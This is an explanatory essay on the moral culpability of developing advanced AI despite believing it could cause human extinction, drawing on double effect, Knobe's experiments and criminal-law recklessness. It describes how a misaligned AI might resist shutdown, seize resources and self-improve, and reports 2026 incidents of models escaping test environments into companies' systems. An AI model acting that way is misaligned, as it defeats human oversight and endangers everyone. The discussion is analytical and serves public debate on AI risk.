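# Is It Morally Culpable to Pursue Advanced AI Knowing It Could Cause Human Extinction?

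## Why people build a technology they say could end humanity

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work. It includes superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several companies are trying to build advanced AI, and many of their leaders and employees believe it could kill everyone. Extinction risk is the probability of that outcome. Critics inside and outside the companies ask whether it is wrong to keep building advanced AI while believing this, and whether the people who do so deserve blame.

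The dispute reached a wide public on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Coxon had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had grasped it but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

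Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time a senior colleague agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible developers. Marks stays because he hopes his safety research will make the worst outcomes less likely.

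Outsiders drew opposite conclusions from the exchange. Newport made his accusation in the title of *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, saw the people involved as trapped rather than hypocritical, because they all seem to believe in the danger but none of them believes that stopping on their own would help.

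Others took the whole affair for advertising, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. This suspicion fits Coxon badly, since he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It also doesn't fit the industry's history. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed. The Obsolete Newsletter reviewed technology executives' public statements in late 2024 and found that most heads of the largest firms dismissed the danger or kept quiet about it. If talk of extinction sold products, more of them would have joined in. Still, Hubinger and Marks work for a company that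 gains from looking formidable, so the suspicion cannot be ruled out in every case. A developer who only pretends to fear extinction is guilty of deceit, but that doesn't settle whether developers who sincerely fear it are wrong to build the technology.

### What the leaders have said, and what their numbers are about

In January 2023 Altman described the bad case as "lights out for all of us" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*). According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, the danger he could see clearly was accidental misuse. Four months later he signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes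 that no leader of Meta had signed.

Altman's tone has varied since then. In November 2023 he said he did not think we would all go extinct. In September 2026 he called the risk of extinction "unacceptable" and, when asked whether it was 10%, said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026).

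Others do offer a figure, which insiders call "p(doom)", for probability of doom. In Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei said he hated the term just before giving his own number. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an older and wider range from Amodei. The newest numbers come from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, whose November 2026 lecture Wilkins (2026) covers in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*.

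| Who | When | Chance | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical machine learning researcher in a survey by AI Impacts | 2022 | 5% | Extinction or a similarly severe outcome | Nolan |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | By 2025 | 10–25% | Something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | *Making Sense of the Death Race* |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Axios |
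| Elon Musk, xAI | By September 2025 | Up to 20% | "Doom", not further defined | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer | August 2026 | 10–20% | "Doom", not further defined | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade | Nolan |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation | November 2026 | About 20% | Within a year, misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally | Wilkins |
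| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover, if developers build as fast and as carelessly as they can | Wilkins |

Of these figures, only Hubinger's is specifically for the death of every human. A takeover, in which AI systems take control of the world from people, might leave many people alive, and Amodei's "really, really badly" could include many outcomes short of extinction. The estimates also cover different periods, from one year to no stated limit, so averaging them or quoting them all as odds of extinction would be a mistake. Hinton has since addressed extinction specifically, telling the BBC in September 2026 that 10% was a reasonable estimate, as Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) records.

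These figures are guesses. Hinton himself says that anyone who gives one is "really just making a wild guess", and *The problem with P(doom)*, by the economist Tim Harford (2026), mocks the practice as making up a number. The guesses also vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. This is a good reason to distrust any exact figure, but it does less to excuse a developer who sincerely believes the chance is one in ten, because the moral charge depends on what that developer believes while building.

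### How advanced AI might cause extinction

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) breaks the usual short argument that advanced AI is dangerous into claims about capability and motivation. The first is that people could build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, and could do so fairly soon. The second is that such a machine may develop goals quite different from ours and put them ahead of human welfare, unless its makers align it with human values. Häggström says the claim about timing is the most open to debate.

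The problem with an AI's goals begins in training, when developers adjust an enormous set of internal numbers until the system's outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour as they would for ordinary software. Marks concedes that the available methods can "nudge" a system towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align it. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist its operators and take what people need to live, even if it did not hate them. It could do this without a robot body by paying or persuading people to act for it, attacking power and water systems, or designing a biological weapon. If AI systems also took over the work of improving AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, their abilities could outgrow human abilities too fast for anyone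 to correct a mistake. Separately, a malicious person or state could use advanced AI to make weapons that kill on the same scale.

People disagree about how near this is. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report judged that the systems of its day could not bring about a loss of human control. That summer, however, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and into the computers of real companies, although nobody had asked them to. No one died, and the break-ins fell far short of a takeover. Still, they showed that a system could act against its developers' wishes in the outside world, a step in the argument that had until then been conjecture.

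### Four positions behind the same work

To say that "they" are knowingly risking everyone's life is to lump together people who believe quite different things.

Some builders deny the danger. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large models, told a journalist in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology and compared it to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped in 2018. People who sincerely deny the danger are not, strictly speaking, knowingly risking extinction, though one can still ask whether they ought to know better.

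Others accept the danger but think the benefits are worth the risk. PC Gamer's *CEO of OpenAI says misuse of artificial intelligence could be 'lights out'* reports that Altman, in the same interview where he described his worst case, called the best case "so unbelievably good that it's hard for me to even imagine". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI, and he puts his own at 2%. As Häggström retells it, Aaronson reasons that many other things threaten to wipe us out, and AI might save us from them.

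A third position is that AI is coming regardless, so holding back changes little or hands the work to someone worse. Coxon and Marks both attribute this position to Anthropic. Musk put it more bluntly in June 2025, saying that "you can either be a spectator or a participant" and that he would rather participate. A month later he gave a reason that is hardly a moral argument, saying that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

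Finally, successionists hold that it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity, so they may not regard human extinction as a failure. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked his audience whether it would be so bad if AI killed us all, given that we too succeeded earlier forms of life.

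One person can hold several of these views, and people often move between them. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has argued both that America must beat China to advanced AI and that the mere possibility of its benefits makes it necessary to try. The distinctions matter because an argument that refutes one view may not refute another. For example, proof that the risk is real would refute those who deny it, but not Page's position.

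### Wrong acts, blameworthy people and the value of a gamble

An act is wrong if the person ought not to do it, and a person is culpable for an act if he or she deserves blame for it. Someone can do wrong without being culpable. A nurse who injects a patient from a vial that the factory mislabelled does something she ought not to do, but if the patient dies, nobody should blame her, because she had every reason to trust the label. People can also deserve blame when no harm results. Most people would blame a driver who speeds past a school at closing time, even if he hits no one. Similarly, developers could deserve blame for gambling with everyone's lives, even if the gamble succeeds.

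Someone accused of wrongdoing can offer a justification, which is a reason that makes an otherwise wrong act permissible, or an excuse, which is a fact that removes or reduces the blame for a wrong act. If a driver goes through a red light to get a dying passenger to hospital, after checking that the road is clear, she has a justification. If she goes through it because her brakes failed without warning, she has an excuse, because the act was wrong but not her fault. Defenders of AI development need to be clear about which they are offering. "The benefits outweigh the risk" is an attempt at justification. "I was under enormous pressure" could at most be an excuse. "Someone else would have built it" might be either, and people often say it too briefly to show which they mean. Coxon's word "gambling" suggests recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

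Arguments about whether a risk is worth taking usually rely on expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a raffle ticket costs £2 and has one chance in a hundred of winning £100. The expected prize is 0.01 × £100 = £1, so the buyer loses £1 on average. Häggström applies the same arithmetic to an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, which gives an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. At 10%, Hubinger's lower bound, the expected toll is 800 million, not counting anyone not yet born. A defender of AI development may weigh these deaths against the lives and wealth that AI would bring if all went well.

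Häggström does not think such a calculation is decisive when the probability is minute. Decision theorists have long disputed whether a tiny chance of a vast loss should dominate a choice, a puzzle they trace to Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God. But one in ten is not minute, so a developer who shares Hubinger's estimate cannot use that puzzle as an excuse. Häggström also warns against applying a limit on tolerable risk to one product at a time. If each new model carried a separate 2% chance of extinction, which is within Aaronson's limit, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98 to the 35th power, or about 49%.

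Comparing gambles by expected value doesn't settle whether anyone may impose a favourable gamble on people who never agreed to it. The moral question here concerns a person who helps build advanced AI, believes there is a real chance it will kill everyone, and could do other work instead. Is it wrong for that person to continue, given the potential benefits and what rivals would do? If it is wrong, how much blame does the person deserve?

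## Intending harm, foreseeing it and accepting a risk of it

Accelerationists want companies to build advanced AI as fast as possible, or at least faster than they do now. Nearly all of them hope that nobody will die. They want cures, wealth and longer lives, and those who admit there is some risk of extinction would be glad if it disappeared. So they object when critics liken them to murderers. A murderer wants someone dead, whereas an AI developer wants a working product and accepts some danger.

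Philosophers distinguish intended harm from foreseen harm. A person intends harm when they aim at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A nephew who poisons his aunt to inherit her house intends her death as a means, even if he is fond of her. A person merely foresees harm when they expect it as a side effect but do not aim at it. An engineer who opens a motorway knows that some people will die on it, but her plans don't depend on their deaths. A developer who puts extinction risk at 10% differs from the nephew even more than the engineer does, because the developer expects only a chance of harm.

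### The doctrine of double effect

The best-known account of why this contrast matters is the doctrine of double effect. It goes back to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if he means to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the general idea is that it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Joseph Mangan's version of 1949 has four conditions, and a permissible act must meet them all:

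1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The standard illustration is a pair of wartime pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill civilians nearby. Suppose both raids kill the same number of people, both pilots know this beforehand, and both raids shorten the war equally. Many people still think the terror bomber acts wrongly and the tactical bomber may act permissibly. The doctrine's explanation is that only the terror bomber needs the civilians to die.

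An AI developer looks much more like the tactical bomber. Training a model is not wrong in itself, and nobody's death would help to bring about the results the developer hopes for, such as cured diseases and higher incomes. The remaining condition is proportion, and the resemblance to the bomber does not show that the developer meets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is a plain misreading of the doctrine to think that harm is permissible merely because it was foreseen and not intended. A doctor may give a dying patient a dose of morphine that might shorten his life if nothing weaker will relieve his agony, but she may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose, even though she would again intend only to relieve pain.

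Most modern defenders of the doctrine add that a person must keep the side effects as small as possible and look for less harmful ways to the same end. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that soldiers who foresee civilian deaths must accept extra danger to themselves, or give up some military advantage, to reduce them. The international rules of war likewise require armies to warn civilians of an attack where circumstances permit, and to move those under their control away from military targets where feasible. A developer can't move anyone out of range of a superintelligence, but she can give up speed, revenue or a lead over rivals to lower the risk. If she could do so and refuses, then on Walzer's view she can no longer defend her conduct by appealing to her good intentions.

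The doctrine of double effect makes some allowance for uncertainty. In the Catholic tradition, weighing good against harm includes considering how likely the harm is, so a 10% chance of a death counts for less than a certain one. But it also includes considering how bad the harm would be, and nothing a tactical bomber does comes close to killing everyone. Some critics of the doctrine, including Alison McIntyre, think that the demand for proportion is too vague to settle hard cases, and that settling them requires more specific principles about when people may cause a given kind of harm. If they are right, a developer who cites double effect still has most of her defense to make.

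Some defenders of AI compare developing it to performing a dangerous operation. The surgeon intentionally exposes the patient to a risk by operating, but she does so because the patient would otherwise almost certainly die. A parent who throws a child from the window of a burning house reasons in the same way. Both replace a larger danger to someone with a smaller danger to the same person. The comparison holds only if humanity faces a greater danger of extinction without advanced AI than with it. Someone who puts the extinction risk from AI at 10% would therefore need to believe that the risk without AI is even higher, which is a much stronger claim than saying that AI would bring large benefits.

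### The failure test

People often hide their intentions, sometimes even from themselves. To find out whether someone intended harm, the legal philosopher Antony Duff proposed asking whether the plan would have failed if it had harmed no one. He called this the test of failure. If every civilian reaches a shelter before the bombs fall, the terror bomber has failed and will have to come back, while the tactical bomber has still destroyed his factory and can be relieved that no one was hurt.

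By this test, a typical developer does not intend extinction. If a company builds superintelligence and everyone lives, the company has got what it wanted. The same is true of Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk above 10%, and it would still be true if he put it at 90%. The test identifies what someone is aiming at but doesn't measure how much danger they will tolerate to achieve it.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022, wants AI to advance with as little restraint as possible. Its critics have accused it of wanting humanity gone. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes its aim, for anyone who takes the prospect of advanced AI seriously, as being to "accelerate the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". But Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the movement under the name Beff Jezos, said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript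 for Guillaume Verdon* (December 2023) that people will most likely augment themselves with AI, and that augmented humans and purely artificial minds "both will coexist". He complained that people portray the movement as reckless. In his view, customers will not buy AI that misbehaves, and firms that deploy it should be liable for what it does, so the market will select for safe systems. He also argued that we should hurry because we have a responsibility to the future people a larger civilisation could support.

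Verdon's plan therefore passes the failure test as easily as a developer's does, since nobody has to die for it to work. But he is predicting coexistence, and someone can expect humans to survive without making their survival a condition of success. The movement's founding document, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, written in July 2022, comes closer to leaving that condition out. The movement's goal there is to grow intelligence and civilisation across the universe, and it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that minds need not run on living tissue.

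It therefore helps to reverse Duff's question and ask whether the plan would still have succeeded if everyone had died. For Hubinger the answer is plainly no. Given the views Verdon expresses on the podcast, his answer is also no, at least in part, because the future people he wants to make room for would never exist. But someone who took the founding notes literally, and cared only that conscious minds go on spreading, might have to answer yes, provided that the machines were conscious. Such a person does not intend our deaths but is indifferent to whether his plan includes them, and the distinction between intended and foreseen harm does not describe well what is wrong with that indifference.

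Even a person who wants AI to replace humanity may not intend anyone's death. If he wants the machines to kill us, he intends our deaths, as the terror bomber intends the deaths of civilians. But he may only want people to hand over control and dwindle peacefully over generations, and then a massacre would not be part of his plan. When Richard Sutton asked whether it would be so bad if AI killed us all, he expressed a readiness to accept extinction, but not an aim to bring it about.

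The distinction between intending harm and foreseeing it faces a well-known difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. In his 1980 lectures on morality and consequences, Jonathan Bennett pointed out that even the terror bomber doesn't strictly need dead civilians. He needs the enemy to believe they are dead until the war is over, and his plan would still have worked if they all came back to life afterwards. If that means he doesn't intend their deaths, the doctrine has lost its best example. Warren Quinn tried to repair it in 1989 by asking instead whether a person deliberately involves the victims in something for his own purposes and they come to harm through it. On Quinn's version, a successionist who forced people out of power to make room for machines, and so caused their deaths, would be in the more serious category even if he had hoped they would survive. A developer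 who merely released a dangerous product would not be, because her plan makes no use of the victims.

### Whether intention can make an act wrong

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought the whole approach was confused. In a 1991 article on self-defence, she imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a target that includes a munitions factory and a children's hospital. Under the doctrine, she argued, we would have to tell him that he may if he intends to destroy the factory, but not if he intends to kill the children. She found this absurd, because the pilot cannot learn whether the raid is permissible by examining his own motives. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war.

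T. M. Scanlon developed the point in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He argued that people use moral principles both to decide what to do, by considering the facts for and against an act, and to assess how someone decided. Intentions matter a great deal to the second use. On this view, a bad intention cannot by itself make a permissible act wrong, though it can show that the person reasoned badly or cared about the wrong things. Scanlon allowed that intentions can matter indirectly, because they help to predict what someone will do next.

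The argument implies that if training a certain AI model is permissible, it remains so even when one of the engineers secretly wants humanity to end, unless her wish affects what she does. Nor can good hopes for humanity make it right to train a model that it would otherwise be wrong to train, though they can reduce the blame, and perhaps do nothing more.

Defenders of double effect answer by drawing on Michael Bratman's work on planning in the 1980s. An intention shapes the choices that follow, so it is more than a feeling that accompanies an act. Bratman imagined that the terror bomber is also considering a useful troop movement, and then learns that it would prompt the enemy to evacuate the children he plans to kill. He now has a reason to call the movement off. The tactical bomber has no such reason, and would be pleased to see the children leave. Someone who intends a harm is ready to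 act against whatever might prevent it. So when Thomson's pilot asks for advice, we can usefully tell him that he may adopt one plan but not the other.

Scanlon could reply that the wrong lies in calling off the troop movement, and that the intention was only evidence that this would happen. I find it hard to see what would settle the matter for a single raid.

Building advanced AI, however, takes years and thousands of decisions, so intentions make a practical difference. A developer who wants everyone to live has a reason to adopt any feasible safety measure, while a colleague who wanted humans to go extinct would have a reason to sabotage it.

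### What people think of those who do not care

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe went to a park in Manhattan and gave 78 people one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either. Knobe asked whether the chairman had brought about the effect on the environment intentionally, and 82% of those who read about the harm said yes, compared with 23% of those who read about the help.

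Knobe ran a companion experiment, with 42 people, about a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and says he doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. When the order moved the soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 30% said he had taken them out of it intentionally. Many Labs 2, a large replication project that reported in 2018, found the same pattern when it repeated the chairman experiment with almost 8,000 people. They rated how far they agreed that the chairman had acted intentionally on a seven-point scale. The average was about 5.3 for harm and 2.2 for help, a bigger gap than Knobe found.

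The chairman is equally indifferent in both stories, so his indifference alone cannot explain the gap. The stories differ in whether the side effect he ignores is good or bad. People give him no credit for a benefit he didn't care about, but they readily blame him for a harm, even though he wasn't aiming at it. This is awkward for the doctrine of double effect. If people call a side effect intentional *because* they disapprove of it, they can't then cite the intention as their reason for disapproving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the worry with a man who diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. Many would say that he meant to kill the workman, though they would not say it of someone who did the same to save five lives.

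Critics of AI companies may be making the same mistake when they say that developers are *trying* to kill everyone. But the experiment does not show that ordinary people would judge every developer as they judge the chairman. He was told that the harm would happen, whereas developers believe that it might, and many of them clearly care. Mark Phelan and Hagop Sarkissian (2008) found that concern makes a difference. When they described a city planner who felt terrible that his clean-up of toxic waste would increase joblessness, most people denied that he had increased it intentionally. The developer most like the chairman is one who accepts that the product may kill people and does not care.

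### What enthusiasm adds

P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) suggests why the shrug matters. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent it far less. Strawson concluded that blame responds largely to the attitude people's conduct shows towards others, which philosophers now call the quality of their will. Someone can show ill will, as the nephew does towards his aunt, or too little good will, as the chairman does.

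Three hypothetical researchers train the same model at the same company, and all believe it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. One is reluctant, loses sleep over the danger and argues for delay. Another is indifferent and changes the subject when colleagues bring up extinction. The third is eager, mocks the worriers and finds the size of the stakes exciting. If Thomson and Scanlon are right, either all three act permissibly or none does, because they do the same thing with the same likely results. But if what they do is wrong, we have grounds, on Strawson's idea, to blame them differently. The reluctant researcher at least treats other people's lives as a reason to stop. The indifferent one gives those lives little weight, and the eager one enjoys a gamble that should trouble anyone who valued them.

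But a person can feel reluctant without giving anything up. In Delaney's *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, a terror bomber with misgivings about the killings still acts impermissibly, and this still counts against him. A researcher who agonises over her work but keeps doing it has shown that something else matters more to her than her worry, and we need to know what. If it is her salary, her good will towards humanity is not very deep. If she stays because she thinks she can make the model safer, as Samuel Marks says he does, she is offering a justification that depends on whether she is right about her influence. Walzer's demand that soldiers make some sacrifice to spare civilians serves here as a test of sincerity. Jacob Coxon passed that test by giving up his unvested equity when he resigned.

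Enthusiasm is often innocent. A doctor who can't wait for the results of a vaccine trial is no worse than a gloomy colleague running the same trial, and may care more about the patients. Much of the excitement about AI is likewise about the diseases it might cure. Enthusiasm becomes a fault when it crowds out concern for the people at risk, so that the enthusiast stops looking for safer methods or treats the danger as part of the fun. Elon Musk's remark about wanting to be alive to see even a bad outcome is open to that criticism, although one remark is weak evidence of anyone's character.

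Public enthusiasm can also change what a person does. Someone who urges rivals to speed up, recruits students to the cause and campaigns against safety rules may raise the risk more than a quiet engineer does. We can criticise those additional acts without guessing at the feelings behind them. An eager person who sincerely thinks the danger is negligible doesn't believe he is gambling. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he has no p(doom), because he thinks the future is too chaotic for anyone to estimate one. We can infer little about his will from his cheerfulness until we know whether he had good grounds for setting the danger aside.

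### One intended death against a 10% chance of eight billion

Suppose that the nephew's poison is certain to work, that a developer releases a system she believes has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, and that neither has a justification. The nephew intends one death, while the developer intends none and will probably cause none. Which of them does the greater wrong?

The nephew's murder causes one expected death, and the developer's gamble causes 800 million. The two would be equal only if the developer's risk were one in eight billion. Someone who believes in double effect may reply that an intended death is morally worse than a foreseen one and should count for more. If it counted a thousand times as much, the gamble would match the murder at a risk of one in eight million, and 10% is 800,000 times higher than that. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*,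 sides with a critic who thought that Hubinger had more or less made up his figure of 10%. The critic may be right, but the developer's act would still be graver if the figure were thousands of times too high. Some defenders of the doctrine refuse to trade deaths off in this way and hold that killing an innocent person intentionally is wrong whatever the stakes. On that view the nephew's crime can never be justified, but this is no reason to rank an unjustified gamble with everyone's life below it.

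Suppose a man points a ten-chambered revolver with one bullet in it at a stranger's head and pulls the trigger to win a bet that it will only click. By the failure test he does not intend to kill, since he wins if the stranger lives, but hardly anyone would think this clears him. The developer exposes everyone on Earth to the same odds, except that a single pull decides for all of them. If each person faced a separate pull, about 800 million people would almost certainly die. With a single pull, most likely no one dies, and some people will find that less terrible. But if the chamber is loaded, no one survives to mourn the dead or start again.

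Blame is harder to compare. The nephew decided that a particular woman's house was worth more than her life. The developer may wish everyone well and may have worked hard to lower the odds, so she could have better motives than the nephew even if she does the more serious wrong. How much this reduces her blame depends on how much care the situation called for. We expect more caution from a driver carrying explosives than from one carrying sand, so if both glance at their phones at the same junction, the one with the explosives has shown less regard for the people around him.

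## When taking a known risk is reckless

A man who fires a revolver at a stranger to win a bet is culpable even if he hopes the stranger will live. Criminal courts have tried many people like him, so judges and legal scholars have had to work out quite precisely when someone deserves blame for a harm he didn't want. Their theory of blame is useful here even if no court ever applies it to an AI company.

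### Four grades of fault

The best-known version is the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures. Its rules on culpability have influenced American criminal law more than anything else in it, according to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022). The drafters wanted states to give up vague old terms such as "maliciously" and "wickedly" and to use four states of mind instead, which H2O's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks from most to least culpable. Combining the definitions in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* with the offences in H2O's *MPC Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)* gives the following scheme for a killing:

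| State of mind | The killer's attitude to the death | Offence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Aims to bring it about | Murder |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain that it will happen | Murder |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | Manslaughter, or murder if the circumstances show extreme indifference to human life |
| Negligence | Should be aware of such a risk but isn't | Negligent homicide |

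LawShelf illustrates the difference between purpose and knowledge with a woman who bombs an airliner because she wants two of the passengers dead. All hundred people on board die. She kills two purposely and ninety-eight knowingly, and all hundred deaths are murders. A developer who puts extinction risk at 10% has neither state of mind, because 10% is far from practical certainty. If the developer is at fault, it is for recklessness.

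Recklessness is a serious fault in its own right. Under the Code, recklessness is enough for guilt when a statute doesn't specify a state of mind, so a prosecutor has to prove purpose or knowledge only when the statute requires it. English judges reached a similar position in *R v Cunningham* (1957). In the passage that UMKC School of Law reprints, the court held that a person can act "maliciously" if he foresees a kind of harm and takes the risk anyway, even if he bears the victim no ill will.

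For conduct to be reckless, the Code also requires that disregarding the risk be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation, given the nature and degree of the risk, the purpose of the conduct, and what the person knows. A driver who goes slightly over the speed limit on an empty road knows he is adding to the danger, but few juries would call that a gross deviation.

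### Russian roulette as murder

The classic American case of murder by recklessness is *Commonwealth v. Malone*, which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court decided in 1946, before the Code existed. James Malone, 17, was staying with the family of William Long, 13. Malone got a revolver from his uncle's house, and Long found a cartridge in his father's room. Malone then suggested a game of "Russian poker", according to Quimbee's *Commonwealth v. Malone*. StudyBuddy Pro's *Commonwealth v. Malone* reports that the revolver had five chambers and that Long answered, "I don't care; go ahead." Malone put the gun to Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The third pull fired the cartridge, and Long died two days later.

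Malone testified that he had loaded the gun so that it wouldn't fire and had meant no harm. The jury convicted him of second-degree murder anyway, and the judge sentenced him to five to ten years in prison, according to Past Paper Hero's *Commonwealth v. Malone*. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It stressed that pulling the trigger three times on a five-chambered revolver with one cartridge gave a 60% chance of a shot. It held that a person shows malice if he commits an act of gross recklessness from which he must reasonably anticipate that someone is likely to die. Hall Approved's *Commonwealth v. Lovely* shows a trial judge still reading that passage to a jury decades later.

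The same court returned to the subject in May 2026, in the case of Kevin Peters, who had drunk for hours, forced his way out of a parking garage and driven onto a motorway. He reached down for his phone at about 113 miles an hour and hit another car, and two of the people in it burned to death. *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Kevin R. Peters* (Dougherty, 2026) held that malice means consciously disregarding an "unjustified and extremely high risk" of death or serious injury. The conduct has to make death or serious injury very likely, not merely possible, which is why most drunk drivers who kill are not guilty of murder in Pennsylvania.

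Malone's case shows that someone can be a murderer without wanting anyone dead, but it doesn't show that AI developers are like murderers. A developer who believed the chance of extinction was 10% would probably fall short of malice on Pennsylvania's test, because 10% is not "very likely", although no court has had to consider a defendant who endangered everyone at once. Malone also had no reason to pull the trigger except the fun of the game, whereas developers say they are trying to cure diseases and end poverty. Ordinary recklessness is a more plausible charge, because it requires only that the risk be substantial and unjustifiable.

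A developer who caused extinction would never stand trial for it, so a criminal charge could matter only if it applied before anyone died. In many American states, recklessly putting someone else in danger of death or serious injury is a crime called reckless endangerment. Some people who want AI companies stopped have suggested that this offence already covers building advanced AI, though they admit they don't know how much expert agreement a court would need to accept that the danger is real. A prosecutor could quote Evan Hubinger's statement that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. But the jury would also hear from experts who think the danger is negligible, and the defence would point out that governments know about the work, permit it and buy the results. It would be hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a developer had grossly deviated from what law-abiding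 people do.

The more developed legal argument concerns governments. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the extinction risk. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing irreversible harm. If they are right, states have a duty to write new rules for developers, but that duty wouldn't make any developer a criminal under existing law.

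### The charge set out as an argument

Leaving courts aside, the Code's definition can be turned into a moral argument against anyone who builds advanced AI:

1. Building advanced AI carries a substantial risk of killing everyone.
2. The developer is aware of that risk.
3. The risk is unjustifiable.
4. Therefore, a developer who goes ahead is reckless.

The conclusion follows almost by definition. The Code's requirement of a gross deviation adds little, since it's hard to see how anyone could knowingly take an unjustifiable risk with eight billion lives and deviate only slightly from decent conduct. So a defender of AI development has to deny one of the premises. Whether developers are aware of the risk depends on what each of them believes, and whether it is unjustifiable depends on the benefits, the alternatives and the rights of the people exposed. That the risk is substantial seems easiest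 to establish, at least against someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%.

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, two philosophers of criminal law, argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that how much risk is too much depends on the person's reasons for taking it. A surgeon may operate on a patient who would otherwise certainly die, even if there is a 30% chance that the patient will die on the table. A man who drops a brick from a bridge onto a quiet road for fun is reckless even if the chance of killing a driver is one in 10,000, which is 3,000 times smaller than the surgeon's risk.

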